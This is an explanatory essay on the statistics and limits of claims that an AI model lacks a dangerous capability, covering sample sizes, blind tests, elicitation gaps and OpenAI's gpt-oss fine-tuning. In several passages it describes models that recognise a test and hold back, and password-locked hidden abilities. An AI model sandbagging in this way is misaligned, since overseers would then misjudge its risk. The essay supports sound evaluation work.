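The statistics blogger Cook uses the rule to argue that finding nothing can be unusually strong evidence. If researchers examine 10,000 tumours and find a mutation in none of them, their margin of error is on the order of 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 if they find it in 40 percent. A reader objected that drawing 1,000 marbles from a box of a million and seeing no black one is almost no evidence against the box containing a single black marble. Even if it did contain one, that result would be 99.9 percent likely. Cook replied that the rule gives only an upper bound, in this case about 3,000 black marbles, and doesn't show that there are none.

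Whether the single black marble matters depends on how many attempts a user can make and whether the user can recognise a success. An attacker who wants working exploit code can have a computer generate and check thousands of versions. A novice growing a virus might need weeks to discover that one answer was wrong, and may manage only a few attempts. But if the true success rate is 2.95 percent, the highest that Team B's result leaves plausible, a user with ten attempts still has about a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Team B should therefore base s on what its novice could do, rather than on how many prompts it can run.

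Kaur calculates how many prompts a test needs so that a model with a given rate of harmful output has less than a 5 percent chance of producing none during the test. The test needs 299 prompts for a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000, 29,956 for 1 in 10,000 and 299,572 for 1 in 100,000. Seven of the eight public test suites Kaur examines have enough prompts for a rate of 1 in 100, but none has enough for 1 in 1,000, since the largest has 2,100. If a model gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, its developer can claim an upper bound of about 1 in 174 on its rate of harmful output.

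A fixed 5 percent standard does not account for stakes. A result that just meets it has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 if a safe model would never produce the harmful output. With prior odds of 0.25, that is enough evidence for loss ratios up to 80. Team A could use the standard, but it would be much too lenient for Team B.

Kaur also gives sample sizes for specific loss ratios. With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, a developer would need 915 prompts with no harmful answer to test for a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 to test for 1 in 10,000. These figures compare each rate with one half as high, which suits a developer that claims to have made its model safer. To claim that a model can't do something at all, the developer would instead compare the rate with zero, which takes about half as many prompts (459 instead of 915). A single confirmed success would refute that claim.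 But if the two possible rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, one harmful answer in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, because even the safer model would produce two or three on average.

In a separate discussion of claims of inability, Kaur mistakenly writes that a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever *n* is". The ratio is close to 1 only when the number of attempts times the success rate is small. In the two-team example, that product is 5 and the ratio is 0.0059. The mistake doesn't affect the sample sizes.

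### Related prompts and positive controls

The calculations so far treat every attempt as an independent trial. But evaluators often write a few prompts and then vary each one to make a family of similar prompts, and a model that fails on one version will probably fail on the others. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, a standard formula from survey research, to get the effective number of independent trials. Here m is the number of prompts in each family, and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results.

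Suppose Team B's 100 attempts are ten versions each of ten prompts, and ρ is 0.1. The correction is then 1.9, so the 100 attempts count as about 53 independent ones. The likelihood ratio rises from 0.006 to about 0.07, and the team would need roughly 205 attempts instead of 108. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends modeling the dependence statistically where it matters.

Developers also need to say what they are counting. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many of those were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not how often a user sending such prompts would receive one. In a preliminary review of nine such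 documents, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

When an expert probes a model and adapts each question to the last answer, the whole campaign is one trial, even if it contains 100 questions. A few campaigns can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a skilled team would elicit the ability from a capable model 90 percent of the time, and an incapable model would never show it. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, and three independent ones have a combined ratio of 0.001, which is more than enough for Team B. To be independent, the campaigns would have to be run by different people who don't share what they have learned.

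Both the 90 percent and the 5 percent in the two-team example need justification. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which evaluators run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability and count how often the procedure works. Kaur says developers often build such reference models but almost never report the success rate. Without that rate, nobody can tell how much evidence a null result provides. A small control still leaves much of the uncertainty. If the reference model succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11 percent. At the low end, Team B would need about 330 failures rather than 108. A control can also mislead if the new model recognises the test and holds back while the reference model does not.

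### Testing in stages and testing for many abilities

Two papers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning extend the statistics of negative findings. In one of them, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a negative capability claim as the hypothesis that a model's success rate is below a set threshold, and work out when test results justify it. They report that several widely cited negative findings came from tests too small to support the policy claims made with them.

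They also propose a sequential test, in which evaluators update the likelihood ratio after every attempt and stop once it is low enough to accept the claim or high enough to reject it. They calculate that this needs up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average when the ability is absent. The reduction depends on whether a model that lacks the ability can still succeed occasionally. If it never succeeds, Team B needs 108 straight failures whether or not the team checks after each one. Sequential testing can reduce the number of attempts when a model below the threshold is allowed an occasional success, but evaluators then also have to choose that lower success rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, criticises one such choice as arbitrary, although it strongly affects how much testing is needed.

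A developer usually tests for many dangerous abilities at once. If a model has 20 of them and each test has a 5 percent chance of missing its target, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one test gives a false all-clear. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend standard corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests may miss its target only 0.25 percent of the time. If the model succeeds in 1 of every 100 attempts, each test then needs 597 attempts instead of 299.

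### What finite tests can certify

The second conference paper, *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), covers when a finite set of tests can support a general claim about a model. It shows that evaluators can estimate average performance on a known range of tasks from random samples, without knowing anything about how the model works. If the model will be used in several settings that have little in common, evaluators may have to sample each one separately.

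Claims about the worst case are much harder to support. The proof compares a system that never fails with one that fails only on a small, hidden block of inputs. Suppose the block contains 1,000 of a million possible inputs, and an evaluator tries 250. The chance of hitting the block is at most 25 percent, and if none of the tests hit it, the two systems give identical results. Wu and colleagues prove that for simple computing circuits this problem remains even if the evaluator chooses each input based on earlier answers.

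"The model cannot help a novice with any prompt" is a worst-case claim, and the hidden block represents the prompts that would work. The proof doesn't cover language models, although Wu and colleagues expect similar results for them. It also applies only to testing from the outside, when results on the tested inputs reveal nothing about the untested ones. They give a counterexample, a family of functions in which any wrong member gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random checks will expose it. Real skills fall between these two cases. A model that understands a laboratory step will probably show it under many wordings of a question, so failed attempts are some evidence of inability. Evaluators who claim that a model lacks an ability should explain why they expect that ability to show up across prompts.

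Barnett and Thiergart argue in a later paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. Bova, Di Stefano and Han similarly treat the most dangerous ability found in testing as a lower bound on what a system can do in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). In the simplest version of their model, the chance of missing that a system has crossed a threshold is e^(−r × d), where e is about 2.718, r is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far the system is past the threshold. With a sensitivity of 2, evaluators would miss a system one unit past the threshold 14 percent of the time and a system a tenth of a unit past it 82 percent of the time.

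At a sensitivity of 2, Team B would meet its limit of 0.004 if its developer had set the threshold about 2.8 units below the dangerous level. The danger is that the model improves by more than those 2.8 units between tests.

### When the whole test could miss the ability

More attempts help only if a capable model could succeed in them. Even a capable model would fail every time if the testers left out a tool that the task requires, the grader rejected correct answers, or the model held back whenever it detected a test.

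Suppose there is a probability f that the whole test is blind in this way. A capable model can then fail every attempt for two reasons. Either the test is blind, or it works and the model was unlucky n times in a row:

R = f + (1 − f) × (1 − s)^n

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero but f does not change, so if f is 2 percent, R can never fall below 0.02. For Team B's 100 attempts, R is about 0.026 instead of 0.006. Team A is still well within its limit of 0.4. Team B can never get R down to its limit of 0.004, so the eight extra attempts it seemed to need would not be enough. With prior odds of 0.25 and a 2 percent chance of a blind test, no number of failures can justify treating the model as incapable when the loss ratio is above 200. The 2 percent is only an illustration, and a real assessment would need to replace it with evidence about how often elicitation fails in practice.

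In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) describe the same problem in scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening has calculated only its chance if the argument is sound. The theory or model might be wrong, or the arithmetic might contain a mistake. Suppose the chance of such a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, 1,000 times the calculated risk. They apply this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and conclude that its risks were larger than the official estimates.

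A reader who finds a flaw in an argument should go back towards what they believed before seeing it, rather than adopt the opposite conclusion. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that gives one candidate a near-certain chance of winning. If the model is broken, the reader should go back towards their earlier estimate, in this case 50 percent. Similarly, if Team B's test can't detect the capability, the probability that the AI model has it goes back to 20 percent. In another of the essay's examples, someone gives a ticket a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players. A flaw in their reasoning would require no such correction, because their estimate is the same as their starting point.

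Software engineers met a related limit when they tried to show that aircraft control programs were reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Extrapolating from the improvement as bugs were removed didn't help much either. Judging by the trend for one program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

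In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also concluded that the reliability people demand of critical software is often near or beyond the state of the art. Their work began with requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

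Butler and Finelli allow that engineers could verify very high reliability in a system that receives an input only once a month, if they can test each input in a tenth of a second. AI developers have a similar advantage because they can run tens of thousands of automated attempts, far more than most attackers could make by hand. Automation helps them detect rare successes, but it doesn't fix a test that can't detect the capability, and it doesn't help with human trials, where each attempt needs a participant.

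Positive controls could show that the method rarely misses a capable model, but the rule of three applies to them as well. To be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 0.4 percent, as Team B requires, evaluators would have to test about 750 independent models with the ability and detect it in every one, and no developer is likely to have that many.

Using a second method that fails for different reasons is more realistic. If two methods each have a 2 percent chance of being blind and are independent, the chance that both are blind is 0.04 percent. Given enough attempts with each, Team B could then meet its limit at a loss ratio of 1,000, and would fall just short at 10,000. A shared weakness would undo most of this gain. If there is a 1 percent chance that something blinds both methods, such as a model that recognises every kind of test, R stays above 0.01. Butler and Finelli found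 the same problem with a popular remedy for unreliable software, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer takes a vote on their outputs. They argue that experiments cannot establish that the versions fail independently, at the required level of reliability.

### Guessed inputs and very large losses

The prior odds and the loss ratio aren't measured, and one could object to a calculation based on guesses, but the number of attempts isn't very sensitive to either. Team B would need 78 failures if it started at 5 percent instead of 20, and 135 if it started at 50 percent. The success rate and the chance of a blind test matter much more, and evaluators can at least gather evidence about those.

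The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the loss ratio, L, that a decision implies. Under the assumptions of the two-team example, a developer that releases a model without safeguards after 100 failures is acting as if L were no higher than about 676. If it accepts a 2 percent chance that the test was blind, the figure drops to 155. Critics who think a false negative would be 10,000 times as bad as a false positive can then say exactly where they disagree. Kaur wants developers to publish the loss ratio and prior odds with their results, which would make such disagreements easy to locate.

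A harder version of the objection concerns where the prior comes from. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises arguments that assign a strong claim a probability such as 1 percent without new evidence and then rely on enormous stakes to justify the conclusion. Someone could use such an argument to demand endless safeguards for any model. The criticism is fair, and a prior should come with reasons, such as the results of earlier models or what experts think the task requires. The same criticism applies to a developer that assigns a convenient prior of 0.1 percent. Since OpenAI already treats its earlier models as High in biology, a 20 percent chance that the next one has a related ability is not far-fetched.

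As L grows, the limit on R approaches zero, and any chance of a blind test will eventually exceed it. The developer must then treat the model as capable, but this usually means adding safeguards, which is much less drastic than withholding the model. If safeguards impose little burden, false positives do little harm, so L is large and the developer should simply add them. The objection that this rule forbids too much is stronger for a developer that wants to publish a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model.

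Many alarming values of L also come from counting the worst harm imaginable from a false negative instead of the expected harm, which is usually far smaller. Suppose a pandemic would kill 10 million people, and releasing a capable model without safeguards would raise the chance of one by 1 in 100,000. The expected harm from the mistake is then 100 deaths. Treating the harm as infinite because a catastrophe might end civilisation gives no guidance, since restrictions could also lead to such a catastrophe, for example by slowing work on vaccines.

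False positives can cause deaths too. If unnecessary restrictions would delay medical research enough to cause one death, L in this example is 100, and the developer needs 63 straight failures, assuming a capable model would succeed on 1 in 20 attempts. If the delay would cause 20 deaths, L is 5 and five failures are enough. At 25 deaths, L is 4, and the developer could treat the model as incapable without any tests because its prior odds are already low enough. Skipping the tests would be reckless if the estimate of 1 in 100,000 were too low. At 1 in 1,000, the same 25 deaths would give an L of 400, which no number of failed attempts can support if the test has a 2 percent chance of being blind.

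The rule therefore doesn't always favour caution, and anyone who claims that a false negative is vastly worse has to estimate the harm from both errors. Such estimates can miss that the harm from a false positive may last only months, because a developer can lift restrictions when better evidence arrives. People may also reasonably give extra weight to irreversible harm by counting a false negative as more harmful.

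### Judging risk without probabilities

Some people doubt that evaluators should give probabilities at all when they know so little. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes from ignorance.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that you will roll a star, in the technical sense of how strongly the evidence supports it, is 1/6, because you have seen a star on only one of the six sides. Its Plausibility, which is whatever the evidence against it leaves open, is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. The difference between the two figures is your ignorance about the three sides you haven't seen. You could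 instead put the probability of a star at 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one, but that figure leaves out the unseen sides.

Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to one, for their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both correspond to a probability of 0.25, but an expert who gives the first has strong evidence that no catastrophe is coming, while one who gives the second has almost no evidence either way. Policymakers who hear only "25 percent" can't tell the two apart. Lohn wants them to also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

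These questions suit negative capability claims well. A developer that has tested a model for months and one that has barely tested it could both report a 5 percent chance that the model has the capability. If the second developer reported honestly, its triplet would consist mostly of ignorance, showing readers that further tests could easily change the result.

Lohn's method also handles unreliable sources. He imagines a witness, 80 percent reliable, who accuses a suspect. The accusation supports guilt to degree 0.8, but the remaining 0.2 doesn't support innocence, because an unreliable witness tells us nothing. Suppose Team B's failures would settle the matter if its test worked, and the test is 98 percent reliable. Its triplet would be [0, 0.98, 0.02], with no evidence that the model is capable and a Plausibility of 2 percent that it is. This is the same 2 percent that limited the likelihood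 ratio. Because the team avoids guessing a prior, its result is more cautious than the roughly 0.5 percent from the probability calculation, which uses one.

Team B still needs a rule for acting on the triplet. If the team compares Plausibility with its limit on the odds, it will add safeguards whenever it is somewhat ignorant and the stakes are high. If it uses Belief, it could release almost any model that hasn't yet shown the ability, including one that nobody has tested. A rule that considers only the worst possible outcome avoids probabilities, but the team would then add safeguards whatever the test results, so testing would be pointless. For the results to affect its decision, the team has to decide how much weight to give its ignorance, which is close to choosing a prior. Lohn's questions are therefore more useful for reporting evidence than for replacing the decision rule. A developer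 could publish the triplet next to the likelihood ratio, so that readers can see how much of the remaining risk comes from bad luck in the attempts and how much from not knowing whether the test works.

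## The elicitation gap between test scores and what a model can do

Team B's test could miss an ability because the testers set the model up badly. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark consists of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two runs used different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

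More reasoning didn't make up for the weaker harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort, then 54.8, 59.3 and 62.7 percent at the three higher settings. Because the gains were shrinking, an evaluator might have concluded that the model couldn't score far above 63 percent. With the other harness, it scored 96.7 percent even when the reasoning setting was "none".

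OpenAI had run into the same problem in July. The low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had puzzled the company, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

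OpenAI wanted a high score on this benchmark, so it had more reason to look for faults in the setup than a developer has when it hopes to rule out a dangerous capability.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness because it allows fair comparisons between companies' models. Mixing scores from the two harnesses can mislead people. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the Standard harness. The higher score matters more for a claim that a model lacks a capability, because attackers can use whichever harness works best. The 37-point difference applies only to these puzzles, though, and the gap on a biology test could be much smaller or larger.

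### Where the gap comes from

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites experiments from 2023 in which subtle formatting changes shifted the scores of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites an example from Anthropic in which relabelling the answer options, or adding a space before them, shifted a score by about 5 points.

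A model can even show a behavior often under one kind of prompt and never under another. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, asked three models for 300 stories and pieces of advice, and looked for problems solved by divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. He found none, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 1.2 percent. When he asked the models directly for such solutions, they gave them in 75 of 90 trials. The experiment is weak evidence about models in general, since one person judged all the answers and added the direct requests without planning them in advance. But it shows why a statistical limit drawn from a null result applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

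A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. By extending the trend in its scores, they estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level security exercises. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private computer could make that many tries, but an attacker on a live network would risk being noticed. A single-try score may therefore be about right for the attacker on a live network but much too low for the one searching code privately.

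Tools and scaffolding can have larger effects. The best example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Barnett and Thiergart, is GPT-4 Turbo. In an April 2024 test, the model exploited only 5 percent of a set of software flaws of one common type. Two months later, with a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71 percent of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

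Further training can also raise a score, but it may do so by teaching the model something new. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) suggests that a model has a capability if it shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt isn't. This definition suits users who can only send prompts. It matters much less for someone who can retrain the model, because they get the capability whether training reveals it or teaches it.

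Refusals can hide an ability completely. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored zero on a written test about biological threats because it refused to answer. Human experts score about 20 percent on that test. A copy that OpenAI trained to stop refusing and to do better in biology scored higher than the experts.

The gap can also grow after a release. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on how well different elicitation techniques work, notes that people have brought out hidden abilities in models, "sometimes long after initial release". Barnett and Thiergart write that scores on many benchmarks rise steadily even when the model stays the same, because people learn to use it better.

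Finally, a model may perform below its ability during a test, for example because it recognises the test and behaves differently. A low score is then poor evidence of low ability, however carefully the testers wrote their prompts.

### Early estimates of its size

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to express all these gains in one unit. Their compute-equivalent gain is how many times more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain from the tools was more than 20.

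Most of the techniques in their survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The table gives a few of their estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
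| Training to use several tools | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | The same |
| An agent scaffold | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

These figures are historical and are not a guide to current models. Developers now build several of the techniques into their products, so an evaluator may get the benefit without trying. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and put little confidence in any single estimate. Most gains apply to a narrow range of tasks, and nobody knew how far they would add up if combined, so multiplying the rows of the table does not give a valid total.

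Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about 50 million dollars. At that price, 1 percent would cost 500,000 dollars and 0.01 percent would cost 5,000, not counting labour. Very few organisations could have trained GPT-4, but many could afford to improve a similar model if they had its weights.

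### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Evaluators usually can't measure how much of a model's ability they have missed, because they don't know everything it can do. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by making models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password. They knew each model's true level from its score with the password, so they could check how much of that ability they recovered without the password.

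Fine-tuning on good worked examples brought the models close to their full level in writing code, in mathematics and on multiple-choice questions. On tasks that called for a long answer, a single example was often enough to recover most of the ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Even after this fine-tuning, the models clearly fell short of their full level at explaining mistakes in code. Poor examples recovered less of the ability, however many the researchers used. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability, provided the poor examples weren't too poor.

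This helps an evaluator in Team B's position, because virologists already know how to do the difficult step and could write good examples and grade the answers. If the model still failed after training on those examples, that would be much better evidence that it lacks the ability than 100 failures with ordinary prompts. The method helps less with abilities no human has, since nobody could write the examples.

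The experiments have limits even for ordinary skills. The models were small, and the researchers had put the hidden abilities there themselves, so abilities that go unnoticed for other reasons could be harder to recover. Fine-tuning also reveals little about what a model could do with better tools or scaffolding.

### Protocols and positive controls

Elicitation has depended a lot on the skill and patience of individual testers. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist meant to make their work easier to compare. Testers choose a baseline, run a small pilot study, keep test material out of the training data, fix obvious failures and report techniques that didn't work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) also covers elicitation experiments, but only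 for tests that a computer can grade.

With such a protocol, testers can say how much each technique added to the baseline score. If ten different techniques add nothing, an eleventh is less likely to add a lot. The protocol can't show that no better technique exists, and the institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft". The protocol also fits the techniques to the attacker, because a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in skills, expertise and the computing power they can buy.

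Other guidelines cover how to handle the remaining failures. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests how well models act on their own, divides these failures into three kinds.

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model refuses, for example, or a bug cuts off its instructions.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
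- A tradeoff has a fix that helps on one task and does damage on another. A model that checks every step may run out of time, but one that checks nothing will make more mistakes.

Testers first try to remove all three kinds on a set of practice tasks. Then they run the real test. If a spurious failure appears there, they must fix it and rerun the task, or count it as a success. Real failures stay in the score. Suppose Team B reads its 100 transcripts and finds 30 refusals and 10 crashes. The team must rerun those 40 attempts or count them as successes, and only the other 60 are evidence that the model lacks the ability.

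METR also wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. A second team can check this later by trying to beat the score. The declaration seems the most valuable part of the guidelines, because others can publicly show that it was wrong.

METR described its advice as informed guesswork and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* says the procedure is laborious and might take an experienced small team up to a month. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before it delivered its preliminary findings. Testers can also overestimate the model by treating a real failure as spurious, or underestimate it because some easily fixable weaknesses never show up as a specific failure they could correct.

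Positive controls can catch some of these mistakes. METR recommends running the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4 at the time, to see whether it scores about as expected. If it doesn't, the tasks, tools or grading may be faulty. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model like those that Greenblatt and colleagues made. This control is more demanding because the testers have to bring out an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal. A developer that reported both would give readers some basis for judging a null result. Neither control would reveal a technique that all the testers lacked.

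### Buffers below the threshold

Some gap will probably remain. To allow for it, Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, in which developers start safeguards at a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one. If testers underestimate the model by less than the buffer, the safeguards will still be in place in time.

Anthropic's experience in 2024 shows how hard it is to decide how much to allow for the elicitation gap. Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, which the company thought posed little risk. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says that standard methods might have brought "slightly better model performance". A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team was more direct in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, writing that there had been "significant under-elicitation" but that the models were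 so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across.

The employee's argument is sound if the distance is real. But Anthropic measured the distance with the same tests that had underestimated the models. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5 percent would also have looked far from success, yet the same model reached 100 percent two months later.

Anthropic's policy at the time called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic conceded that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues had estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning, one of the techniques missing from some of Anthropic's tests, at more than ninefold on many benchmarks. If that figure had applied to Anthropic's models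 and tests, this omission alone could have used up the whole buffer. The figure came from older models and other tasks, so it may not have applied, but Anthropic had no measurement to rule it out.

The company also extended the time between evaluations from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush. Better elicitation narrows the gap, but a longer interval gives models more time to improve, which calls for a larger buffer.

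Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about warning signs also apply to buffers. A single improvement, such as a new scaffold, may give a model the milder abilities and the dangerous one at once. A larger buffer reduces this risk but produces more false positives, and it doesn't help if the dangerous ability appears before the milder ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Another remedy is for the developer to act as the attacker. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, because anyone who downloaded the weights could train away the model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best methods to train copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

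The result is a strong form of inability argument. If the developer tries to make the model dangerous and can't reach the threshold, an adversary with less skill and money should fail as well. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that, even with "robust fine-tuning", the larger gpt-oss model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

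The training raised the scores on many biology tests. The copy beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, the two did about equally well overall. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High, so it inferred that gpt-oss was below High too.

This part of the argument is fairly convincing because the scores show that the training worked, but it depends on OpenAI having been right about o3. If the company had underestimated o3, it would have underestimated gpt-oss for the same reason. The copy beat human experts on some written questions but did worse than they did at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so the case that it was below High relies on the harder tests.

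The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning made little difference, and no other technique added more than four percentage points. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. These tests therefore had no positive control, meaning a model known to succeed without hints. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores either, although they expected a professional could solve all the simulated networks.

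Many of the copy's failures came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools, or giving up too soon, and had little to do with hacking. METR would probably count some of these failures as spurious and have the testers correct them. Wallace and colleagues treat them as limits of the model's general ability to work as an agent, which extensive earlier training had not removed. They may well have been right about what an attacker could do in August 2025, but a better scaffold might fix these kinds of failure later, when the weights would still be available.

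The study lists other possible shortcomings. The training data were limited, the scaffolds were simple, and an adversary might gain something by restoring biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. But OpenAI's o4-mini had about twice as much biological training data as gpt-oss and did roughly as well on biology tests, so the missing material may not have mattered much.

### Lower bounds and stronger testers

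Barnett and Thiergart argue that no elicitation effort can establish an upper bound on what a model can do. A success proves that the model has at least that much ability. After a failure, somebody may still find a better prompt, tool or training method, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have elicited a model's full ability. They also can't safely conclude that a model will fail at a whole task because it fails at each part. A model that narrowly fails at every part might learn what it lacks from information in the prompt and then succeed at the whole.

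It is hard to dispute that evaluations can't prove a capability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart's further claim, that evaluations don't even provide strong evidence of absence, is too sweeping. If a skilled team fails to elicit a capability after trying many methods, and the same methods have worked on control models, people should be considerably more confident that the model lacks it. How much more confident depends on the quality of the elicitation, which is itself disputed.

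A better reply is that developers often need to know only what certain people could get out of a model, not its absolute limit. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes that testers stand in for an attacker and be at least as capable. In its example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists, and each is likely to be more skilled. If the contractors fail, the terrorists should fail too. Judging this argument mostly means comparing labour and skills, which outsiders can also do.

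Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people, though not for harm by an AI system acting alone. They doubt that anyone has achieved it, and think it "extremely likely" that current evaluations overlook important threats or bring out too little of what the models can do. The disagreement about misuse is therefore over whether testers are stronger than attackers. They may not be in three situations.

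The first problem arises when attackers have the weights. Testers often have advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse and the ability to fine-tune it. These advantages disappear if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, so a claim based on them also depends on the developer's computer security. OpenAI's gpt-oss study is less vulnerable to this problem than most evaluations because OpenAI assumed from the start that the adversary would have the weights.

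Even if testers are better than attackers at drawing out a model's capabilities on the day of the test, attackers may later have better tools. Redwood Research points out that no team can stand in for the whole machine learning research community, whose future discoveries will be available to attackers. It recommends testing again as methods improve. Testers can read the same publications as attackers, so they should be able to stay ahead. Retesting works for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. If the weights are open, a new test may reveal a danger, but the developer can no longer do either.

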